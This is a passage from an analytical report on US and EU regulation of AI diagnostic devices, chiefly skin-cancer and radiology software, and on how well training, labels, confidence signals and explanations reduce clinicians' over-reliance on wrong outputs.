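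SciBase had a commercial interest in keeping the demanding route, because any competitor would have to complete it too. But Grant's concern about updates is reasonable, because doctors who have learned how far to trust a device may misjudge it after its software changes.

In the Federal Register order of March 2026, the FDA replied that companies can still ask for its advice on study design and that the new rule allows different designs for different devices. A company must submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA expects most changes to the algorithm, including a new threshold for a positive result, to require a new 510(k) unless it has already cleared a plan for the change. It accepted that some changes may need new clinical data, but it did not require a new study of users after every update.

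The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit that takes no money from device companies, also opposed the proposal. Its speaker, the medical student James Castro Argueta, said that labels help only people who read them carefully and that many health workers rely on sales representatives instead. He suggested that the software remind users of its purpose and limits. He was wrong that class II would mean no clinical trials or evidence of accuracy for new devices. The FDA can require clinical studies for class II devices, and the final rule requires clinical testing.

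More than 50 people and organisations commented in writing, most of them individual medical professionals. Supporters expected better access to skin care, and one knew of no meaningful harm from several years of similar use in Europe. Opponents feared that untrained users would scan lesions themselves or that doctors would treat the output as a diagnosis. The FDA agreed that untrained users would present different risks and kept the devices restricted to prescription use by trained physicians.

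In response to the panel, the FDA said that the law does not require data from everyday use before the agency writes special controls, and that data from a single device can be enough. It also argued that class II was suitable because a doctor weighs the output with other information. A doctor who relies too heavily on the output therefore removes part of the protection that justified the lighter regulation.

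### From dermatologists to family doctors

Several panel members asked whether the change would open these devices to family doctors or the public. Ashar asked them to concentrate on the two devices for dermatologists. In January 2024, 18 months later, the FDA authorised DermaSensor through the De Novo route, which created a separate device type. Its intended users were the doctors whom the 2010 panel had not wanted to use MelaFind.

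DermaSensor's conditions of use resemble MelaFind's, including the rule that physicians scan only lesions that already worry them, but they do not require a dermatologist's expertise. DermaSensor's use in family practice partly justifies this, because a false alarm there leads first to an appointment with a specialist, whereas one in a dermatologist's office can lead directly to a biopsy. But a false all-clear is more dangerous in family practice, because a patient who is not referred may never see a dermatologist.

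Some commenters in 2022 wanted the FDA to let general practitioners use the devices it proposed to reclassify. The agency refused in its 2026 order, writing that "different users present different risks" and that a trained specialist's assessment was important for safe use. It referred to the separate device type for other physicians. Under these rules, doctors with less training in skin cancer can use DermaSensor, while MelaFind's successors are for doctors with more. The rules are consistent if the FDA judges each device on evidence from its own users.

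The boundary between the two groups has also become less clear. MelaFind's conditions defined physicians trained in skin cancer as dermatologists. The 2026 rule gives dermatologists only as an example and does not say how much training would qualify other physicians. Laypeople remain outside both groups. When the FDA published the order, it had not authorised any app for the public to assess skin lesions.

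### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The final rule, 21 CFR 878.1820, took effect on 24 April 2026. The rule does not mention over-reliance, but the FDA's accompanying explanation gives two examples of failing to follow the protocol for using a device: over-relying on the output, and using the output alone to decide what to do with a patient. By listing these separately, the FDA recognises that a doctor can consider other information and still over-rely on the device.

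In response to the panel's concern that accuracy might drift over time, the FDA also pointed out that the software in MelaFind and Nevisense does not change with use. But it acknowledged that doctors' accuracy with a device may change, or may differ from the results of retrospective premarket studies, such as those that use stored cases. It classified this problem as use error.

The table compares the main controls in the Federal Register proposal with those in the final rule. The last column shows how useful each control is for detecting over-reliance.

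| Control | 2022 proposal | 2026 rule | Could it detect over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of doctors using the device | Must improve detection or diagnosis | Must be superior to unaided accuracy, in the intended patients and expected conditions of use | Yes, if the company reports lost and gained decisions separately |
| Sensitivity of the output | No minimum | At least 90% for lesions with high metastatic potential (likely to spread), or a clinical reason for less | No, but it limits false all-clears |
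| Surveillance after sale | None | Required unless the FDA waives it | Yes, if it records the doctor's decisions before and after the result |
| Human factors assessment | Intended users can use the device correctly "following user training" | Intended users can use the device safely | Yes, if the test includes wrong results |
| Label: training | Describes the training required before use | Same | No, it only informs |
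| Label: interpretation | Helps users interpret the output | Also identifies the risks of misinterpreting it | No, it only warns |
| Label: limits | Describes situations in which the device may fail | Describes limits and groups of patients for whom it may not work as expected | No, it only warns |
| Label: adjunctive use | States that the device is not a standalone diagnostic | Also states that it is not for confirming a diagnosis | No, it only warns |

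The FDA dropped the words "following user training" without explaining why. Companies might now have to show that doctors can use the device safely without special training, which would be a harder test. Or the FDA may have thought the words unnecessary, because the label must still describe the required training. The rule does not require doctors to prove they have learned to handle wrong results. Paula Bourelly, a dermatologist on the panel, had asked for mandatory training, with competence checks that doctors would repeat whenever the software changed. The FDA replied to the panel that it already counted poor training among the causes of false results and use error.

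The rule also requires tests of whether a device gives consistent results with different operators and in difficult conditions. These tests can reveal handling errors, but they do not measure how much weight a doctor gives to the device's result.

### How a device could pass despite over-reliance

The requirement that doctors be more accurate with the device than without it is the strongest new control before sale, because it tests the doctor and the device together. But a doctor can become more accurate overall while accepting every false all-clear. Suppose a dermatologist working alone would biopsy 80 of 100 melanomas, and the device flags 90, the minimum that the rule normally allows. If their errors are independent and she always follows the device, she misses 8 melanomas that she would have biopsied alone and biopsies 18 of the 20 that she would have missed.

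If she accepts all 8 false all-clears but only half of the 18 correct warnings, she biopsies 80 − 8 + 9 = 81 melanomas. That is one more than before, even though she abandoned every correct decision that the device contradicted. A study would need many cases to confirm so small an improvement. Reporting the 8 losses and 9 gains separately would reveal the problem, but the rule does not require companies to do so.

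Whether a study shows an improvement also depends on which measure of accuracy the company chooses. The FDA chose not to specify one, so that companies could adapt their studies to each device. In DermaSensor's reader study of all suspicious lesions, the physicians' AUC rose while their share of correct referral decisions fell slightly.

The rule concerns doctors' "diagnostic characterization" of lesions, which may not match what they do next. One commenter wanted the main test to be whether dermatologists make better decisions about biopsies. The FDA agreed that a device should improve doctors' decisions, but the rule does not mention biopsies. A study of diagnoses alone would miss errors like those of the breast imaging residents who gave the correct score but then followed the software's wrong estimate.

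The minimum sensitivity of 90% reduces the number of false all-clears that doctors see, but it doesn't show how many doctors accept them. A commenter recommended that the lower end of the confidence interval also exceed 90%, but the FDA did not write this into the rule. If a device detects 18 of 20 melanomas, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be below 70%. MelaFind had to meet a stricter target in its main study, a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

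The minimum does not apply to DermaSensor, which belongs to the other device type. In its main study, DermaSensor detected 24 of 29 melanomas, which would have fallen short of the minimum. It detected 42 of 44 in a second study, which would have passed. A company with the same results under the new rule could repeat the main study or argue that a lower sensitivity is clinically acceptable.

The rule does not require companies to include wrong results in their human factors tests. In the Federal Register order, the FDA lists human factors testing, precision testing and labelling as the measures against use error, and clinical testing and surveillance as the measures against false results. A company that followed this list closely might look for over-reliance only in its human factors test, although the clinical tests would provide far more decisions to study.

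Skelsey told the panel that she was less optimistic than the FDA about what labelling can achieve. She was also concerned that patients might believe they had received a complete skin examination because the doctor had used an expensive device. The rule requires the statements only on the device's label and does not require doctors to explain them to patients.

### Surveillance after clearance

If the FDA requires surveillance, the surveillance must show that the device still meets the premarket standards, which include a requirement that doctors be more accurate when they use it. The FDA set out the timetable it generally expects but left room to negotiate.

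| Step | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| Company submits a full study protocol | Within 30 days of the clearance letter |
| FDA and company agree on the protocol | Within 90 days of the clearance letter |
| First patient enrolled | Within 6 months of protocol approval |
| 20% of patients enrolled | Within 12 months of protocol approval |
| 50% of patients enrolled | Within 24 months of protocol approval |
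| All patients enrolled | Within 36 months of protocol approval |
| Final report | 3 months after the last patient's last follow-up |

The company should also send progress reports every year, and enrolment reports every six months if it falls behind. If it uses all the time allowed, the final report will arrive about three and a half years after clearance, plus the time needed to follow up the last patients. Doctors can use the device throughout. Alam was sceptical of surveillance because collecting data on a device already in use does not change how doctors use it.

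Rotemberg was more hopeful and described a suitable design. Researchers would regularly sample cases from ordinary practice and compare the software's output with the doctor's decision and the biopsy result. To identify over-reliance, they would also need the decision the doctor made before seeing the output, and follow-up of patients who had no biopsy. The FDA's timetable allows for follow-up but does not set a minimum length.

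The FDA can waive surveillance if it decides that the premarket data are sufficient. It requires surveillance partly because results from retrospective studies may differ from results in practice, and it wrote that the requirement only "partially" addresses this concern. If the FDA waived surveillance because of a retrospective reader study, the concern would remain unaddressed, since the rule's other controls are all premarket tests or label statements.

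## How do other rules for diagnostic software deal with over-reliance?

The FDA's special controls for radiology software that helps to diagnose suspected cancers do not include surveillance after sale, so the agency has none to waive. Most of what the FDA knows about how doctors use such a program comes from tests done before it is sold.

### Reader tests for radiology software

The rule, 21 CFR 892.2060 in the eCFR, dates from January 2020. A company must use a test plan fixed in advance to show that its program improves readers' performance in the intended patients when readers follow the instructions. The company can choose among several measures, including the ROC curve, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. As with skin devices, a program could therefore pass because the readers' AUC rose, even if their decisions did not improve.

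The test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other diseases, for the company to estimate performance in each. This could reveal that readers do worse with the program in one group of patients. But the rule does not require separate results for the cases that the program got wrong, which would show over-reliance. Many companies could produce these results with little extra work. The rule already requires a standalone test, which shows where the output was wrong, and a company that uses the same cases in its reader study also knows what each reader decided about them.

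The label must describe the intended users, the "recommended user training" and how readers should use the program. It must also summarise the tests and their results. The rule does not require anyone to complete the training. Unlike the 2026 rule on skin devices, it does not list a human factors test among the special controls.

Two related rules, 892.2070 for software that marks suspicious areas and 892.2090 for software that both marks and characterises them, also require evidence that readers improve. The rule for triage software, 892.2080, instead requires the company to show that the software effectively moves urgent scans up the radiologist's queue, for example by showing that doctors reach those scans sooner. The radiologist still reads every scan, but might search one less actively knowing that the software did not flag it, as the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment did with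 unmarked cancers. A test of waiting times would not reveal this over-reliance.

### Did the FDA delete automation bias from its guidance?

Some decision support software is not legally a medical device. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on it. The software must meet four criteria:

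1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

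Under the fourth criterion, whether software is legally a device depends partly on how much clinicians are intended to rely on it. Skin cancer devices do not meet the first criterion, because the FDA counts images taken for dermatology as medical images.

Law firms disagree about what happened to the discussion of software automation and automation bias when the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the agency removed it, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* and Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) report that the agency moved it. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed both versions of the guidance, the new one as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), so readers can compare them directly.

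| | 2022 text | January 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Main discussion of automation bias | Under criterion 3 | Under criterion 4 |
| Definition, with errors of commission and omission | Included | Included, in the same words |
| Urgent decisions increase automation bias | Included | Included |
| A single output may make automation bias more likely than a list of options | Included | Deleted |
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
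| Risk scores | Fail criterion 3 | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some of them |

The FDA kept the discussion but moved it, so Sheppard Mullin's description fits only the section on criterion 3. The FDA also deleted a warning, which matters more than the move. In the 2022 version that Innolitics transcribed, the agency argued for regulating software that gives a single answer, partly because a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information.

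Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion and remains a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for it. This is Gonzalez and Newberger's reading, and it is more accurate than Cooley's conclusion that such software can now be "non-device" software. The difference is small for a developer today, but the FDA could start enforcing the rules without waiting for Congress.

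Cooley also criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by Cummings. This is a fair criticism of the citation, but newer evidence supports the concern. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy in Qazi and colleagues' trial with ChatGPT and in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment. But neither study compared a single suggestion with a list, so they do not show whether the FDA was right to delete its warning.

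### Software that reaches doctors without review

If software is not a device, or if the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, the developer does not have to show the agency a reader study. The FDA recommends that the developer describe the software's purpose, inputs, general method, data and validation results in plain language, and that the output flag missing patient information. Usability testing may be necessary "in some cases".

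These recommendations help a doctor check the software's reasoning, but they don't show whether she will. The criterion concerns only what the developer intends and what the software makes possible.

The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions follows from its view of automation bias. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid enforcement. If the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance does not show where the line falls between these two examples.

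Another of the FDA's examples is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. It may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the software itself estimates how probable they are. Suppose it shows a single diagnosis for 1,000 patients and is right for 970. The doctors of the other 30 see only a wrong diagnosis, although these are the patients who most need a doctor to think of something else. A list of possible diagnoses might have included the right one.

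A chatbot could have trouble qualifying for this treatment. In a similar example, the FDA still regulates software whose diagnostic recommendation relies on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software*, the revision does not expressly change the FDA's approach to AI. The agency still considers whether the professional can understand the basis for a recommendation, whatever technique produced it.

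The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger consider some of the FDA's earlier oversight of low-risk software too conservative, but they wonder whether the agency has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They particularly worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated.

### Guidance that the FDA has not finished

For AI software that does count as a device, the FDA has drafted more detailed advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The January draft is marked "not for implementation". Henry and Forton (2026), who write for a human factors consultancy, describe its recommendations on use-related risk, interface design and validation testing as fairly extensive. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the draft also explains when the performance of the "human-device team"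 should affect a study's design.

The FDA has been slow to finalize the draft. Its agenda for fiscal 2026 gave second-tier priority to both the draft and guidance on the human factors information that companies should submit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the AI guidance is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Even the final version will not be legally binding.

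The FDA has so far only asked questions about generative AI. It released the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the discussion paper rates risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. The discussion paper also acknowledges that some users may fail to recognise incorrect outputs and rely on them, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

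This framework measures how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong answer, but not how likely people are to rely on it. How strongly the software directs the user is a rough substitute for that likelihood. Two chatbots that give the same kind of advice about the same disease could fall into the same category even if doctors followed one's wrong answers twice as often as the other's. The paper has no immediate effect on doctors because, according to MedTech Dive, no device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

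### Europe's two laws

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) mentions automation bias by name. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The company must enable those people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it when necessary. It must also enable them to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The company can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it to carry out.

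That organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, may be a hospital or a self-employed doctor. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gave a scanner to untrained staff, or punished doctors for disagreeing with its output, would have trouble meeting this duty.

How much a company must do about automation bias depends on how strictly regulators read Article 14. On a lenient reading, a warning and a short course would be enough because they make users aware of the problem, although awareness did not stop Skitka's students from following their aid's mistakes. On a stricter reading, the word "effectively" requires a company to have evidence that users notice and reject wrong output. The stricter reading fits the article's purpose better, because oversight that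 rarely catches mistakes is hardly effective. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that could make the requirement more precise, but they are behind schedule.

The older Medical Device Regulation (2017) covers all medical devices and addresses over-reliance only indirectly, as use error. Manufacturers must reduce, as far as possible, the risks from a device's ergonomic features and the place where people use it. They must consider users' knowledge, experience and training. Their risk analysis must include reasonably foreseeable misuse, and they must try safe design before warnings, as in ISO 14971.

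The regulation also counts use error due to ergonomic features as an incident, so the manufacturer has to investigate when a confusing screen leads a doctor to misread a result. When a doctor reads the result correctly but trusts it too much, it is much less clear that the device's ergonomics were the cause, and the case may never be recorded. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence for its device, but the regulation, unlike the American radiology rules, does not specifically require a study comparing readers with and without the software.

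The two laws overlap by design. Diagnostic software usually falls into a risk class that requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. AI software in those classes is high-risk under the AI Act. The manufacturer can then combine the documents for both laws, and the notified body can check them together. For over-reliance, the AI Act mainly adds duties for hospitals and an explicit mention of automation bias. It also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but these would help researchers count lost referrals only if they included the doctor's first decision.

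### When Article 14 will apply to devices

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The 2024 text set a start date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the cut-off date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, so hospitals could keep using some older products for years without Article 14 applying to them.

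A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 could prevent Article 14 from ever applying to devices directly. It would move medical devices to another part of the Act's list of product laws, and most of the high-risk duties would then not bind manufacturers and hospitals directly. Instead, the Commission would take the Act's requirements into account when writing detailed rules under the device laws. Supporters say this would spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. The effect on over-reliance would depend on whether the Commission carried over the provision on automation bias and the hospital's duties, which have no close equivalent in the Medical Device Regulation.

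From February 2025, Article 4 also required companies and deployers to make sure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have replaced this requirement with a duty on the Commission and governments to encourage such knowledge.

### The human and the AI as a team

Britain's device law keeps the wording on use error from an older EU directive and does not mention automation bias. In October 2021 the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published ten principles of good machine learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada. The seventh is to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team" rather than the model in isolation. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, issued its own principles in January 2025.

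This principle addresses a weakness of testing a program without doctors. A regulator who tested only the program in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment would have expected a benefit that did not occur. But the average result for doctors working with a program can hide cases in which they abandon a correct decision. The principles are also voluntary and do not set a test method or a minimum result.

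### Who has to act, and on what evidence

| Rules | Who must act | What they require about reliance | Evidence of how clinicians perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radiology controls for detection and diagnosis | Manufacturer | Readers must improve overall; the label describes how to use the output | Test of readers with the software |
| US guidance on exempt decision support | Developer | The professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation | None submitted to the FDA; usability testing in some cases |
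| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Reduce use error, by design first | Clinical evidence, but no specified reader test |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Manufacturer and hospital | Enable users to stay aware of automation bias; assign competent people | No specified reader test |
| International principles | Manufacturer, voluntarily | Consider how the human and the AI perform together | No set method |

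None of these rules requires anyone to count how often clinicians follow wrong output. The American radiology controls come closest, because over-reliance lowers the readers' scores and can make a product fail. The AI Act is the most explicit about the problem and the only one that gives hospitals a duty, but a manufacturer might satisfy it without testing any doctors. Combining the two approaches would be stronger than either, since a manufacturer can measure reliance before sale but cannot control the workload or staffing of the hospitals that buy its product.

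### The dispute over lighter rules

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells radiology software, asked the FDA to let experienced manufacturers skip premarket review for new products of the four types described above. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) explains that a manufacturer would have needed at least one earlier clearance for a related type and a plan for monitoring, transparency and training after sale. The existing special controls would have remained in force, but the FDA would no longer have checked the evidence before sale.

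Harrison.ai's argument is about access. The company writes in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026) that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and that X-rays taken at night may wait a long time for a reading. A patient whose X-ray is still unread has no correct diagnosis to lose through over-reliance, so even software that misleads some doctors may be better for that patient than a long delay.

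Reader studies also become impractical as software covers more diseases. Suppose a program looks for 100 findings and a study needs 50 X-rays showing each one. If every X-ray showed only one finding, the study would need 5,000 X-rays, and 15 radiologists reading each X-ray twice would make 150,000 readings. Real X-rays often show several findings, so the number could be lower, but the study would still be expensive. Harrison.ai endorses a public comment's suggestion that standalone tests should replace reader studies as the main evidence, because clinicians routinely verify what AI recommends.

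The experiments on over-reliance contradict that premise. Only a study that includes clinicians can show how often they accept a wrong recommendation. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, a program's accuracy did not reliably predict the accuracy of its users, so standalone tests are not a reasonable substitute.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. One of its usual conditions for an exemption is that users can readily detect harmful changes in a device before anyone gets hurt, or that such changes would not materially increase the risk of a wrong diagnosis. The petition argued that radiologists could see any problem by looking at the images. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the doctor reads the scan. With a suspicious mammogram, for example, she may need a biopsy to find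 out whether the software was right. If a radiologist consults software because an image is hard to judge, she cannot catch all of its mistakes by looking at the image, however careful she is.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The RSNA, a society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small improvements. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, argues in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* that the current process filters out weak algorithms. The American College of Radiology suggested that accreditation could add safeguards beyond those that apply to the manufacturer. Accrediting the places that use AI would bring American practice closer to the AI Act's duties for hospitals.

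Over several years, the FDA put every application under one product code for this kind of software on hold, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance. The FDA cites these holds to show that an earlier clearance does not prove that a company can test its next product properly, while Harrison.ai cites them to suggest that the agency expects too much. The holds alone cannot settle this disagreement, and it would help to know how many companies only had to explain their methods better and how many had products that performed worse than they had claimed.

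The FDA suggested another route, a predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future updates. Once the FDA clears the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application each time. Harrison.ai welcomes these plans but argues that they don't make the evidence requirements any less demanding for software that looks for many findings.

The disappointing results of the first mammography software showed that strict premarket review has limits too. That is a reason to collect better data after sale, and the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale if strong monitoring follows. Harrison.ai also offered monitoring, but its petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's plan. Monitoring only the software's accuracy would also miss over-reliance, because the software can perform exactly as it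 did in tests while doctors check it less and less.

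## Do training, labels and display design reduce over-reliance?

Doctors who are told to trust diagnostic software less might follow less of its correct advice as well as less of its wrong advice. Researchers have to measure both effects before they can say that a remedy for over-reliance works.

In an invented example of 1,000 cases, a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The software contradicts her right answer in 80 cases and her wrong answer in 180. At first, she switches to the software's answer in half of all disagreements. A general warning lowers that rate to 30%. If a signal beside each result instead marks 70% of the software's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones as doubtful, she switches in 10% of disagreements when she sees the mark and in 50% when she doesn't.

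| | Right answers abandoned (of 80) | Wrong answers corrected (of 180) | Right decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40 | 90 | 850 |
| General warning | 24 | 54 | 830 |
| Signal beside each result | 18 | 83 | 865 |

The general warning prevents 16 harmful switches but also 36 helpful ones, so the doctor does worse than without it. The signal helps because it appears mostly beside wrong output.

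### Courses, practice and feedback

General teaching about AI does not fully protect doctors from its mistakes. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a 20-hour course and still made many errors when given flawed advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again enrolled only trained physicians in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which required at least 10 hours of teaching, including hands-on practice, according to its ClinicalTrialsFinder entry. Neither trial had an untrained group, so the courses may still have reduced over-reliance.

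Medical schools are also trying such teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that combines a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with practice on a chatbot. Researchers could conclude that such teaching reduces over-reliance only if, given the same wrong advice, students who had taken it rejected more of that advice than students who had not. A lecture may have much the same effect as the general warning in the table.

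Practice with a device's errors could be more useful, although the following recommendations are proposals rather than trial results. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends a pause whenever the output conflicts with the patient's condition. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues want training on common AI failures and teaching based on disagreements between radiologists and software, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

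Such practice should help most when the software fails in recognisable ways. If a skin scanner often missed melanomas without dark pigment, doctors could learn to doubt an all-clear for a pale lesion. They could learn only that the device makes mistakes if the melanomas it missed looked like the ones it caught.

Practice with errors could also make doctors trust a device too little. Few of DermaSensor's all-clears are wrong, so if half the all-clears in a training session were wrong, doctors might conclude that an all-clear is worthless. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, cites studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw errors, even though the software was performing as expected. Trainers could limit the loss of trust by telling doctors how rare the errors are in practice, but they would have to test whether that works.

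Feedback from real patients would show doctors errors at their true frequency. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane suggests writing one line about every disagreement with the software, so that after a year a department knows where its tool fails. With a skin scanner, though, false alarms come to light far more often than false all-clears. Doctors would mostly learn to discount warnings, which could increase under-reliance, and would trust all-clears as much as before.

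Missed cancers are also too rare for one doctor to learn much from. Ten doctors who each scanned 100 suspicious lesions a year and pooled their cases would see about six false all-clears a year, but only if someone followed up with the patients they had sent home.

### Labels and stated error rates

A label can change a decision only if the clinician reads it, remembers it and applies it to the patient. DermaSensor's human factors test showed that participants knew the instructions at the time, but it did not show how much they would remember a year later.

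Knowing how accurate a system is may not be enough for people to rely on it appropriately. In Huang and colleagues' study, family doctors gave an AI tool less weight than a dipstick with the same stated accuracy. In Skitka's simulated flying task, students often followed an aid that they knew was fallible. Neither experiment compared people who had this information with people who did not, so the information may still have helped somewhat.

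A doctor who remembers from the label that the device misses one cancer in 20 still has to find a reason to doubt a particular negative result.

Publishing a system's error rates might also influence doctors by easing their legal concerns. In an interview with AJMC (2026), the researcher Bernstein said that telling people these rates reduces a radiologist's legal liability. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study felt compelled to follow up doubtful marks for legal reasons. Radiologists like them might dismiss more false alarms if they expected a court to hear how common false alarms are. But Bernstein's finding is about liability, and doctors might not change their decisions in response.

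### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi and colleagues' second trial tested a signal that varied from case to case. The 72 physicians worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

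Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package as a whole improved diagnostic reasoning in these cases.

The result combines all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice. If the whole gain came from this, physicians scored about 15 points higher on the three cases with flawed advice. But the average would be almost the same if they had gained 20 points on those cases and lost 5 on the three with sound advice. Green lights might also have encouraged physicians to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored.

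The trial also combined two remedies: the benchmark figure, which resembles a statement on a label, and the traffic light, which in effect gave physicians a second opinion on each case from three other models. The light seems more likely to explain the gain, because physicians cannot use a single figure for all cases to tell flawed recommendations from sound ones. A trial that tested the two remedies in separate groups could confirm this.

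The light may also work less well on real mistakes. Researchers had inserted these errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Language models may make some of the same mistakes on their own, and the light would then be green beside wrong advice, which could be worse than having no light.

Showing the software's confidence does not always help. Software can show high confidence in a wrong answer, as in Rainey and colleagues' X-ray experiment, and radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study became less accurate when the program's predictions were uncertain. RSNA reports that Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment with invented suggestions, proposed showing probabilities to reduce automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians would also need help interpreting those probabilities.

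The software may nevertheless have useful information that the screen does not show. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When examiners switched to a wrong answer because of the AI, the AI's assessment had often been unstable too. The researchers suggested displaying this uncertainty but did not test it. DermaSensor shows a score only when its result is "Investigate Further", so it does not warn doctors when an all-clear is doubtful.

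### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

An explanation should let a clinician check the software's reasoning and reject bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Hospital clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

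Predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points when the model worked normally. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the researchers made the model systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the decline. The study used models that predicted three common conditions, not chatbots, but later experiments with language models raise the same problem.

An explanation helps a clinician detect errors only if it looks less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose software is right in 80% of cases and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. In 100 cases, it would give convincing explanations for 72 right answers and 17 wrong ones. A convincing explanation therefore raises the probability that the answer is right only from 80% to about 81%. A clinician who becomes much more confident than that is over-relying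 on the explanation.

Language models can easily produce explanations of this kind, because they can usually produce some support for whatever answer they are given. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), three doctors judged diagnoses with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations significantly increased the doctors' agreement with the diagnoses, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

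Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, describe how this happened with an atypical but benign mole. The software had misclassified it as melanoma, and a language model then explained that its two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Xu and colleagues suggest that once an explanation mentions such a feature, people reinterpret an ambiguous picture to fit it. Accepting a fluent explanation also takes less effort than interpreting a heat map, and the explanation can make people feel they understand the diagnosis.

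### What lay people and doctors did with explanations

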